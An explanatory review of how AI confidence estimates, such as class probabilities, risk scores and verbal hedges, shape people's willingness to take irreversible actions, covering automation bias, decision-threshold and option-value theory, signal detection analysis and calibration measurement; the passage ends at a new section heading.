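# How AI confidence estimates affect people's willingness to take irreversible action

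## What AI confidence estimates are and what makes an action irreversible

An AI confidence estimate is any signal from an AI system of how likely its output is to be right. People see these signals when software reads a scan, scores a loan application, summarises intelligence reports or labels a vehicle in drone footage as hostile. The software is usually a decision-support system, which recommends a judgement or an action and leaves the choice to a person. Some of these choices are easy to reverse, but others, such as removing part of a lung or firing a missile, are irreversible. In those cases, it matters a good deal whether a confident-looking output makes the person more willing to act.

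Psychologists who studied cockpit automation were already asking a version of this question in the 1990s. Since then, automated systems have come to supply more of the judgement. A laboratory analyser gives a doctor a reading to interpret. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that AI decision support supplies the interpretation itself, along with diagnostic suggestions and estimates of risk.

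### Numbers, words and implied assurance

The most explicit confidence estimates are numbers. Many AI models that sort inputs into categories assign each category a class probability between 0 and 1, and these probabilities add up to 1. A risk score similarly estimates the chance of an event, such as a borrower defaulting within a year. Language models can also express doubt in words ("I'm not sure, but"), which researchers call verbalized uncertainty. An output can suggest assurance without mentioning confidence, through fluent prose, a standard report format or a missing caveat.

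Take an invented case, a 14-millimetre spot on a chest scan. The same finding might reach the doctor in any of these forms:

- **As a number:** "Malignant 0.82, benign 0.18."
- **As verbalized uncertainty:** "This is probably cancer, but I'm not sure. An old infection can leave a similar scar."
- **As implied assurance:** "CT chest. Finding: 14 mm nodule, right upper lobe. Impression: primary lung malignancy."

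The last version contains no estimate. But a doctor who has read thousands of reports in that layout knows that a radiologist in doubt would normally have added a line about infection, and may take its absence as a sign that there was no doubt. That is often a fair inference when a person wrote the report, but it may not be when a language model did, since the model can produce the same tidy layout whether or not the finding is sound. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes a similar problem in clinical record-keeping, where AI-written notes look professional but often lack depth and context. This commentary on the quality of records gives a reason to think that polished writing can lack substance, but it does not measure how much polish sways the reader.

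Some forms of confidence estimate are easier to check than others. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 82% of the spots it scores at 0.82 turn out to be malignant. A hospital with enough follow-up data can check this by counting the malignant spots. "Probably" is harder to check because different readers take it to mean different things, and a missing caveat is harder still.

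A confidence estimate differs from both a track record and a recommendation. A track record, such as "this system is right 90% of the time," describes accuracy over many cases but doesn't identify the doubtful ones. A recommendation depends on more than the estimate. Even if a doctor fully accepts that a lung spot has an 82% chance of being malignant, they may be right not to operate because of the patient's age, the state of the other lung, or how little harm a month's delay would do.

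### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

An irreversible action is one whose effects cannot be undone, or can be undone only at a cost close to the harm itself. This definition draws on *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008), which notes that every loss is irreversible in some sense because time runs one way, so that somebody who plays tennis this afternoon never gets the afternoon back. The paper therefore suggests treating irreversibility as "a continuum, not a dichotomy", and asking at what cost an effect can be reversed.

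An irreversible action can be trivial. Sunstein's example is pulling a wisdom tooth, a permanent loss that hardly anyone mourns. Irreversibility matters when the loss is also large, and for more than one reason. Economists stress that committing early gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Sunstein takes the standard illustration from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagine a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to clear-cut logging. If the authorities don't yet know what the forest is worth, it is worth giving something up in order to wait, because preserving the forest now still lets them log it later, while logging can't be undone. The value of waiting is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Sunstein's other reason comes from ethics. Some losses are different in kind from anything offered in exchange,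 so even generous compensation doesn't restore what was lost. Sunstein (2010) applied both ideas to public health and medical practice in *Irreversibility*, while still calling the concept "poorly defined".

Medical decisions vary widely in how reversible they are. A doctor can stop a tablet after two days, and most of its effects will fade. A course of chemotherapy may leave some lasting damage, and a surgeon who removes a lobe of a lung cannot put it back. Financial decisions are generally easier to reverse, but they vary too. An investor can usually resell a bond at a modest loss. A company that resells its office computers gets much less than it paid for them, and it cannot recover what it spent on an advertising campaign. A lender who has paid out a five-year loan usually cannot undo the decision.

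Intelligence assessments are harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. An analyst can withdraw one with a short note, which is enough if nobody has acted on it. But withdrawing it changes little once a government has relied on it to expel a diplomat or expose an informant. The distinction is clearer in military targeting. Continuing to watch a vehicle leaves the decision open, at least while the vehicle stays in view, but a strike that kills the people inside cannot be undone.

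Failing to act can also be irreversible. If a doctor doesn't order a biopsy and the spot is a cancer that spreads before the next scan, the chance of a cure may be gone, and an AI output of "benign, 0.96" may have been the reason for the doctor's decision. A bank can likewise cause a permanent loss by refusing a sound firm its last possible loan, as can an air-defence crew by holding fire on an incoming missile. Sunstein calls this "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", meaning that there may be permanent losses on every side of a choice. Because inaction can do permanent harm, it matters whether AI confidence makes people too ready to hold back, as well as too ready to act.

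### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and appropriate reliance

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, in research for NASA on how pilots use cockpit computers. *Automation Bias*, which they wrote with colleagues, defines it by the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which means following the machine instead of checking for themselves. One kind, a commission error, is acting on wrong automated advice, without verifying it or despite evidence against it. The other, an omission error, is failing to act because the system gave no alert. In the biopsy case, operating on a harmless scar because the software flagged it would be a commission error, and missing a tumour because the software didn't flag it would be an omission error.

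*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer, with gauges to monitor and a map to follow. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. For six of the 100 events, the aid gave no alert when a response was needed. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it.

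When asked afterwards, these students estimated on average that the aid's recommendations were about 82% accurate, but the true figure was 94%. They still followed its mistakes, so automation bias doesn't seem to require an inflated opinion of the system.

Automation bias was also hard to reduce. In Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, neither an order to verify every recommendation nor the word "Verify" on the screen reliably reduced commission errors, and a second crew member didn't help either. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but didn't change omission errors. Professional pilots were susceptible too. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Some pilots also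 "remembered" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), links lax monitoring to several tasks competing for attention, and reports that experts are prone to it and that simple practice doesn't prevent it. The term "automation bias" has since spread from aviation to AI in general. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use it in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a Georgetown University policy brief, for over-reliance that persists despite contradictory information.

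People also sometimes reject automated advice that is as good as, or better than, the alternative, which is called algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast how well MBA students had done, using the students' application data. Participants first saw how far off a statistical model's forecasts were, how far off their own were, both, or neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate, but people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human after the same mistake.

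Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), by contrast, report in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and note that the public already relies heavily on algorithms to choose films, routes and dates. This conflicts less than it seems to with the work of Dietvorst and colleagues, who expected people to trust a model they had not yet seen err. That may matter particularly for irreversible decisions, because someone facing a rare, one-off choice has often had little opportunity to see the system fail.

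Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that this requires telling right advice from wrong in each case. A person who accepts everything from a system that is right 90% of the time will do well on average, but will also accept the wrong 10%, which could include a recommendation for an unnecessary and irreversible operation.

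### Belief, threshold and checking

Suppose a surgeon thinks it 60% likely that the spot on the scan is cancer, and would operate only at 80% or above. The software shows 0.9, and the surgeon operates. There are at least three ways this could have come about:

1. **Belief.** The surgeon took the score as evidence and now thinks cancer 85% likely.
2. **Decision threshold.** This is the probability of being right above which a person chooses to act. The surgeon still thinks 60%, but with the software's score on file to share the blame, 60% now feels like enough.
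3. **Checking.** The surgeon would normally have ordered another test, which would have shown an old scar, and this time didn't bother.

The patient's record looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Better calibration helps if a miscalibrated score has given the surgeon a mistaken belief, but it does little if the surgeon has stopped ordering tests. Whether AI confidence makes people more willing to take irreversible action is therefore three questions, one about each effect, and the effects can occur together.

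Skitka came close to separating a failure to check from too much belief in the computer, using a set of written scenarios. In one, a pilot's computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges point to the other. Students saw both messages, along with the stated reliability of each source (50%, 80% or 90%), and decided which engine to shut down. They mostly followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the original flying task had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and discounting them. This evidence is indirect, because the students were shown the conflicting information and nobody tracked where participants in the flying task had looked. But it suggests that the problem was more a failure to check than too much belief in the computer.

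In another scenario, students played a nuclear plant supervisor whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. They tended to side with whichever source called for a shutdown, and the tendency was stronger when failing to shut down could release radioactivity. Skitka calls this an action bias. It is not obviously a mistake, because a shutdown would cut off electricity for some hours, while a release of radioactivity can't be undone.

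Most studies of AI advice can't separate the three effects because they measure only whether people followed the advice. A common measure is the switching rate, the share of trials in which a person changes an initial answer after seeing advice. A switch could reflect any of the three effects, and without the right answer for comparison, it doesn't show whether switching was wise. Raees and Papangelis looked for experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found 22 that met their criteria, 20 of which used novices. They excluded several others for recording only accuracy, agreement or switching.

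Experiments that vary reversibility are even rarer. In the forecasting study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants could not switch after choosing between the model's forecasts and their own, but the stakes were low because they could lose at most a ten-dollar bonus.

*The Effect of Decision Task Characteristics on Decision Behavior* (Huffman, 1978) is one of the few direct tests of whether people treat irreversible decisions differently, though it did not involve AI. Huffman gave 40 students descriptions of business decisions, such as whether to move an office or which of two employees to lay off, and varied whether the decision maker could reverse the choice later. On a 100-point scale, the students judged that irreversible decisions needed more effort (66 against 59) and more analysis (67 against 61). They also thought such decisions needed more time. People seem to believe, then,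 that an irreversible choice deserves more care. But the students were judging hypothetical firms, and Huffman did not test whether anyone actually took more care, or whether they would after seeing a confident answer from an AI.

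## Theory: how sure one should be before acting, and when to wait

A person who can put rough numbers on the outcomes can use decision theory to work out fairly exactly how sure they should be before acting. They can then calculate how much difference an AI confidence estimate should make, and how much is lost when the estimate is wrong.

### The treatment threshold

The standard rule comes from medicine. In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer considered a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient, with no further tests available. They looked for the doctor's decision threshold, the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good.

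The threshold depends on the benefit of acting when right (B) and the harm of acting when wrong (H). For medical treatment, *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines B as the difference that treatment makes to a patient who has the disease, and H as the damage it does to a patient who doesn't.

Take the surgeon from the earlier example, who may remove part of a lung because of a spot on a scan. Suppose the patient is frail and the suspected cancer grows slowly, so that operating is worth 10 units if the spot is cancer and costs 40 units if it is an old scar. If p is the probability of cancer, then operating gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, compared with leaving the spot alone. Operating is better when

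pB > (1 − p)H

and rearranging this gives the threshold:

p* = H / (H + B) = 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.80

At 80%, an expected gain of 8 units exactly cancels an expected loss of 8.

Djulbegovic and colleagues write the same formula as 1/(1 + B/H), which shows that the threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives an example of a low threshold and one of a high threshold. Doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on a lung.

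The threshold also varies between people. A patient who counts the harm of needless surgery double has an H of 80, which raises the threshold to 0.89. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* adds that the threshold depends on how ill the patient is, since withholding treatment does more harm to a very sick patient. The formula is more useful as a standard to compare doctors' behaviour with than as a description of it. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds have typically looked implausibly far from those doctors use.

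### Checking first, and the value of waiting

The 80% threshold assumes that the surgeon has to decide on what they already know. Suppose instead that a biopsy would settle the question for certain, at a cost c of 1 unit in discomfort and delay. After a biopsy, the surgeon operates only if the spot is cancer, so the expected result is pB − c. Operating at once gives pB − (1 − p)H, as before. The pB is the same in both, so operating at once is better only when (1 − p)H is less than c, or

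p > 1 − c/H = 1 − 1/40 = 0.975

The surgeon now needs to be 97.5% sure before operating, rather than 80%, because it is worth giving up 1 unit to avoid even a small chance of losing 40. A biopsy is better than leaving the spot alone once pB exceeds c, which happens at 10%, so it is the best choice between 10% and 97.5%. If c were more than 8 units, a biopsy would never be worth doing, and the threshold for operating would return to 80%.

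Real tests can be wrong and carry risks. Pauker and Kassirer allowed for this in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing. Suppose the biopsy detects 90% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of scars. Testing is the best choice when the probability of cancer is between about 38% and 95%. A less accurate test is worth doing over a narrower range, but in this example the surgeon still needs far more than 80% confidence to operate without a biopsy.

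Now suppose that a mistake could be undone for 2 units in total, as it might be if the treatment were a course of tablets. H falls from 40 to 2. With a perfect check still available for 1 unit, the bar for acting at once falls from 0.975 to 0.50, even though the evidence is the same.

The higher bar for irreversible surgery reflects the value of waiting, as in the earlier redwood forest example. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that this value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. The surgeon's calculation uses plain averages, with no penalty for risk, and the biopsy is still the better choice at 97%. Claude Henry published a closely related analysis the same year.

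OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for this value of waiting: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. The surgeon's case shows why all three are needed. If the spot is certainly cancer, the surgeon learns nothing from the biopsy. If a mistake can be undone without harm, the surgeon doesn't need to guard against it. And if no test could tell cancer from scar, waiting wouldn't help, and a surgeon who is 85% sure should operate. The same 85% can justify either acting or waiting, depending on how much there is still to learn, which is why Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser want intelligence analysts to say how much an estimate could still change.

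Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to business in their 1994 book on investment under uncertainty. A company that builds a factory today gives up the option of building it next year, when it will know more about demand. The expected profit should therefore cover the value of that lost option as well as the cost of the factory. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how Dixit and Pindyck's option value relates to Arrow and Fisher's earlier one. In the surgeon's case, at a probability of 85%, the biopsy's information is worth 6 units. After subtracting 1 unit for the biopsy itself, the surgeon is 5 units better off than by operating at once. Arrow and Fisher's option value roughly corresponds to the 6 units, and Dixit and Pindyck's to the 5.

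### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the AI gives the spot a 0.98 chance of being cancer, and the surgeon believes it. But the AI is overconfident, and only 85% of the spots it scores at 0.98 are actually cancer. The expected results, in units, are:

| Choice | If the chance is 0.98, as stated | If the chance is 0.85, the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Operate at once | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| Biopsy first | 8.8 | 7.5 |
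| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |

On the stated figure, skipping the biopsy seems 0.2 units better, so the surgeon operates at once. The true expected result of doing so is 2.5 units, compared with 7.5 if the surgeon had done a biopsy first, a loss of 5 units. Over 100 such patients, 15 lose part of a lung unnecessarily, for a total loss of 600 units, compared with a loss of 100 units from doing biopsies on all 100.

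The true probability of 0.85 is still above the 80% treatment threshold. If no biopsy had been available, the surgeon would have been right to operate, and the AI's overconfidence would have made no difference. The harm comes entirely from skipping the biopsy, which suggests that overconfidence is most dangerous when an easy, informative check is available and the person decides they don't need it.

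The losses from overconfidence and underconfidence are also unequal. If the AI had been underconfident, stating 0.85 when the truth was 0.98, the surgeon would have ordered an unnecessary biopsy and lost 0.2 units. If a mistake could be undone at a loss of 2 units, overconfidence would have done no harm here, because acting at once would be the best choice at either 0.85 or 0.98. The accuracy of scores near the top of the scale therefore matters a great deal when an action is irreversible. A system could be well calibrated between 0.3 and 0.8 and still do serious harm if it is right only 85% of the time when it states 0.98.

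The same reasoning applies to an AI output that encourages inaction. Suppose the cancer is aggressive and operating in time is worth 100 units rather than 10. A biopsy is now worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer is above 1%. Even if the score is perfectly calibrated, an output of "benign, 0.96" leaves a 4% chance of cancer, so it doesn't justify sending the patient home without a biopsy.

### Acting more often with the same threshold

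A surgeon who always requires 80% confidence before operating will still operate more often if the AI's estimates raise her confidence above 80% for more patients. Good confidence estimates are supposed to change decisions in this way, so an increase in irreversible action isn't in itself a sign of a problem.

Under Bayes' rule, a person should update a belief by multiplying the starting odds by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the new evidence turns up when the spot is cancer than when it isn't. A surgeon who thinks cancer is 60% likely has odds of 1.5 to 1. If half of all such spots are cancers, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 has a likelihood ratio of 9, so the new odds are 13.5 to 1, or about 93%. But this assumes the score is independent evidence. If the AI is responding to the same ragged edge that worried the surgeon, part of its score repeats what the surgeon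 already knew, and 93% is too high.

People don't follow this rule closely. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without seeing an AI's probabilities. The AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. On a scale where 1 is full Bayesian weight, the radiologists gave an estimated weight of 0.88 to their own reading and 0.26 to the AI's probability. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image.

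With those weights, the surgeon who starts at 60% and sees a score of 0.9 ends up at about 72% and doesn't operate, while one who starts at 75% ends up at about 82% and does. Neither has changed their threshold. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a similar pattern when the AI gives a qualitative recommendation instead of a probability. People moved their beliefs towards the advice but kept some weight on their own first assessment, even though the AI was often more accurate.

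### How the threshold itself could fall

The threshold is H/(H + B), so it can fall only if the person comes to see the harm of a mistake as smaller or the benefit of acting as larger. An AI output could lower the threshold this way without changing the chance of cancer.

Shared blame, mentioned earlier, is one way an AI score can lower the threshold for acting. A surgeon who operates needlessly may face a complaint, a lawsuit and guilt, as well as an injured patient. Suppose that having the AI's score on file halves the harm the surgeon feels, from 40 units to 20. The threshold then falls from 0.80 to 0.67, and the bar for operating without a biopsy falls from 0.975 to 0.95, although the patient's own loss does not change. A person may also come to see the harm as smaller, for instance because a routine-looking report makes a drastic step feel ordinary.

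*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which people incur an extra personal penalty if they depart from an algorithm's recommendation and turn out to be wrong. The paper gives two reasons to expect this: institutions may audit or criticise people who overrule the system, and people may treat the recommendation as a reference point and feel a loss more strongly when they have departed from it.

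In the surgeon's case, suppose the AI recommends operating, and a surgeon who leaves a cancer alone against that advice loses an extra 10 units. This has the same effect as doubling B, so the threshold again falls to 0.67. But the bar for skipping the biopsy stays at 0.975, because a surgeon who orders one will still find the cancer and avoid the penalty. So unlike shared blame, fear of overruling the AI gives the surgeon no reason to skip the biopsy. If the AI instead recommends leaving the spot alone, and a surgeon who operates wrongly against that advice loses an extra 40 units, the threshold rises to 0.89.

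This can happen even when the AI gives only a number. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor may read a high risk score as a recommendation to order a test. A score of 0.9 could then both raise the surgeon's belief and lower the threshold for acting.

The best evidence that something like this happens comes from bail hearings in Kentucky. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in state law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Judges could already see whether each defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk, based on a simple points checklist much cruder than modern AI. From June 2011, the law also recommended release without money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, while the method of calculating risk stayed the same. The recommendation added no information about the defendant, so it should have changed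 nothing if recommendations work only by informing judges. Judges should have become more lenient if recommendations work by reducing the blame for a bad outcome.

Across about 131,000 cases, judges' lenient decisions rose by around 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of that increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk level, since the law also required them to consider it. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases, and on that basis put the effect of the recommendation itself at 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a checklist.

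This is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without changing the forecast, but weaker evidence about why. Albright had no direct measure of what judges believed or whom they expected to be blamed. The recommendation came from the state legislature, so some judges may have decided differently because lawmakers had told them what the public wanted. Judges also had to give a reason for overriding it, though a couple of words were enough.

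Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The algorithm is probably no more informative just before an election, so fear of criticism seems the likelier explanation. Here the fear made judges more cautious about release, which fits the prediction that a recommendation can move the threshold either way.

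A busy surgeon may also skip the biopsy because it no longer seems worth the trouble. If the perceived burden of the biopsy rises from 1 unit to 4, the probability needed to operate without one falls from 0.975 to 0.90. More patients then go straight to surgery, even though the treatment threshold is still 0.80 and the surgeon's belief hasn't changed.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists have a standard way to separate how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. Signal detection theory, as they call it, starts from two rates. The hit rate is the share of real cancers on which the surgeon operates, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless scars on which the surgeon operates. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

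sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: k = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A higher d′ means that the surgeon is better at telling cancers from scars. A lower k means that the surgeon is readier to operate on either. (Many papers call the criterion c, which here stands for the cost of a check.)

Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients with cancer and 100 with scars. The first row of this invented example shows the surgeon working alone, and the other two show what might happen with an AI:

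| | Operates on cancers | Operates on scars | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| With AI, readier to operate | 83% | 20% | 1.80 | −0.06 |
| With AI, better at telling them apart | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |

The surgeon operates 80 times without AI and more often with either AI. One AI only makes the surgeon more willing to operate, which raises the total to 103 and doubles the number of needless operations. The other makes the surgeon better at telling cancers from scars, which raises the total to 85 but halves the number of needless operations. A study that counted only total operations would miss this difference in needless ones.

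A lower criterion doesn't prove that the decision threshold has fallen. The criterion is how strong the surgeon's own evidence must be, which should depend on what the AI has already contributed. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person working with an alarm does best with two criteria, a lower one after an alert and a higher one when there is none. Suppose a surgeon's threshold for acting is an 80% probability of cancer. If half of all spots are cancers, the surgeon needs evidence from the scan that favours cancer by 4 to 1. If 80% of the spots the AI flags are cancers, a flagged patient is already at the threshold, and the scan only has to be neutral. For a surgeon with a sensitivity of 1.8, the best criterion drops from 0.77 to 0, while the threshold stays at 80%.

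Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied signal detection theory to how people respond to AI advice. They reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. They counted following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgement, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a sensitivity of roughly 0.4 and a criterion of roughly 0.6, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad and were generally reluctant to change their minds.

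These results count against the idea that people give in to AI advice easily. But they measure willingness to accept advice, not willingness to act. Someone who switches from "cancer" to "harmless" on the AI's advice counts as having followed it, and so does someone who switches from "harmless" to "cancer".

Engineers have used the same measures to compare yes-or-no alarms with graded ones, which show how confident the system is. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) reports an experiment in which 18 graduate students searched X-ray images of bags for weapons at a simulated subway checkpoint. One alarm displayed only "Danger" or "Safe". The other added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for cases where the system was less sure. When the system was right 70% or 80% of the time, the students' sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two alarms. When it was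 right 90% of the time, they did better with the yes-or-no alarm. With the graded alarm, their sensitivity was 1.87, well below the 2.56 the system achieved alone.

The finding that more information about confidence made people perform worse is surprising, and it may not hold up because there were only six students at each level of reliability. Zhou reports the students' sensitivity but not their criterion, so we can't tell from the experiment whether graded alarms made them more willing to stop a bag.

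Other alarm studies have looked at the criterion. In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012) measured both sensitivity and criterion to compare two-state with three-state alarms. Clark and Bustamante compared graded and yes-or-no alarms at the stage when an operator decides whether to investigate an alarm or ignore it, which they treated as separate from the decision that follows. That separation is useful for studying irreversible action because investigating an alarm is usually easy to reverse and shutting down a plant may not be.

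### Showing that a threshold has fallen

To show that AI confidence lowers people's decision threshold, an experiment has to measure belief and choice separately. After seeing the AI's output, participants should state how likely they think it is that acting is right, and then decide whether to act. Researchers can then compare how often people with the same stated belief act with and without the AI. If a confident AI output lowers the threshold, people who say 75% will act more often after seeing it than they would without it. If it changes only their beliefs, there will be no difference.

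Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists use a slider to give a probability for each disease and then make a separate yes-or-no recommendation for treatment or follow-up. A random subset of the radiologists could earn a bonus for accurate probabilities, which gave them a reason to report what they believed. The experiment varied what information the radiologists had, but not whether a mistake could be undone.

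People can also misreport their beliefs. A surgeon who privately thinks cancer is 85% likely after seeing the AI's score may report 75% to avoid seeming led by a machine. If that surgeon then operates, the threshold for operating will seem to have fallen when it hasn't. Researchers could avoid this problem by fixing the probability. They could tell all participants that exactly 75 of 100 cards in a deck are winners, with some hearing it from an AI and others reading it in a plain table. Any difference in how often the two groups bet would then be hard to attribute to different beliefs, at least if both groups trusted the figure.

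The experiment also needs to vary the AI's stated confidence separately from its recommendation, since the Kentucky results suggest that a recommendation has its own effect. It should vary who is held responsible for a mistake, to test how blame affects decisions. It should also offer some participants a check at a known price and record who uses it, to distinguish skipping a check from needing less certainty to act.

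Finally, the experiment has to vary the cost of undoing a mistake and hold everything else constant. With the payoffs used here and a check available for 1 unit, people should act without checking only if they are more than 97.5% sure when a mistake costs 40 units, and more than 50% sure when they can undo it for 2. Real participants probably won't match those thresholds even without an AI, so the experiment should compare people who see a confident AI output with people who don't. If AI confidence makes people treat irreversible choices more like reversible ones, the gap between the two thresholds should be smaller for those who see the output, even among people who report the same beliefs and check equally often.

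## Measurements of how well AI systems' stated confidence matches their accuracy

In the surgical example, the harm came from an AI that stated a confidence of 0.98 when the correct figure was 0.85. Researchers have measured gaps of that size in real systems, along with some much larger and some close to zero. The gap depends on the model, the difficulty of the question and how the system produces its confidence estimate.

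### How a system arrives at a number

A classifier that sorts lung spots into malignant and benign gives each category a raw score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities reflect how strongly a new image resembles the training images in each category, so they are a good guide to accuracy only if the new image comes from patients and scanners similar to those in the training data. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) traces the finding that modern neural networks are overconfident to work from 2017. That work also proposed a fix called temperature scaling, in which engineers divide all the raw scores by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on cases with known answers. The fix can fail when new cases differ from those.

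A language model has no class probability, according to *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*. It writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "C" can serve as a confidence estimate. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2,487 US medical questions in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. Token probabilities were a better guide to accuracy than the models' stated confidence, although the difference was tiny for GPT-4o.

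A token probability measures how likely the model is to write a word, not how likely the answer is to be true. A correct diagnosis may have a dozen possible wordings, each with a low probability. Written reasoning causes the opposite problem. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be: C", the next "C" is almost certain, even if the reasoning was poor. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to compare token probabilities with stated confidence in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026).

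Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tested models that read images, found that written reasoning usually made answer probabilities less well calibrated but improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 comparisons. However, measuring agreement requires several runs and can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that even the best models tested were overconfident by this measure on clinical problems that expose rigid thinking, where their accuracy was low.

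The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask how sure it is. This works with any chatbot, but the reply is itself generated text and can be nearly uninformative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small chat models state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that part of the problem is how models report their confidence. The models it examined had a well-calibrated internal signal of whether they were right, but the signal behind their stated confidence was almost unrelated to it.

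### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total. Take an invented system that has answered 100 questions:

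| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 20 | 60% | 13 (65%) | 5 points |
| 70–89% | 30 | 80% | 21 (70%) | 10 points |
| 90% and above | 50 | 96% | 42 (84%) | 12 points |

ECE = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.10

The system is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, but the ECE of 0.10 doesn't show the direction of these errors. Overall, its average confidence is 84% and its accuracy is 76%.

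ECE also changes with the choice of bins, and a system can get a perfect score even if its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. If this one stated 76% for every answer, its ECE would be zero. Many studies therefore add other measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At a stated confidence of 90%, a wrong answer scores 0.81 and a right one 0.01, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5.

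### How overconfident current language models are

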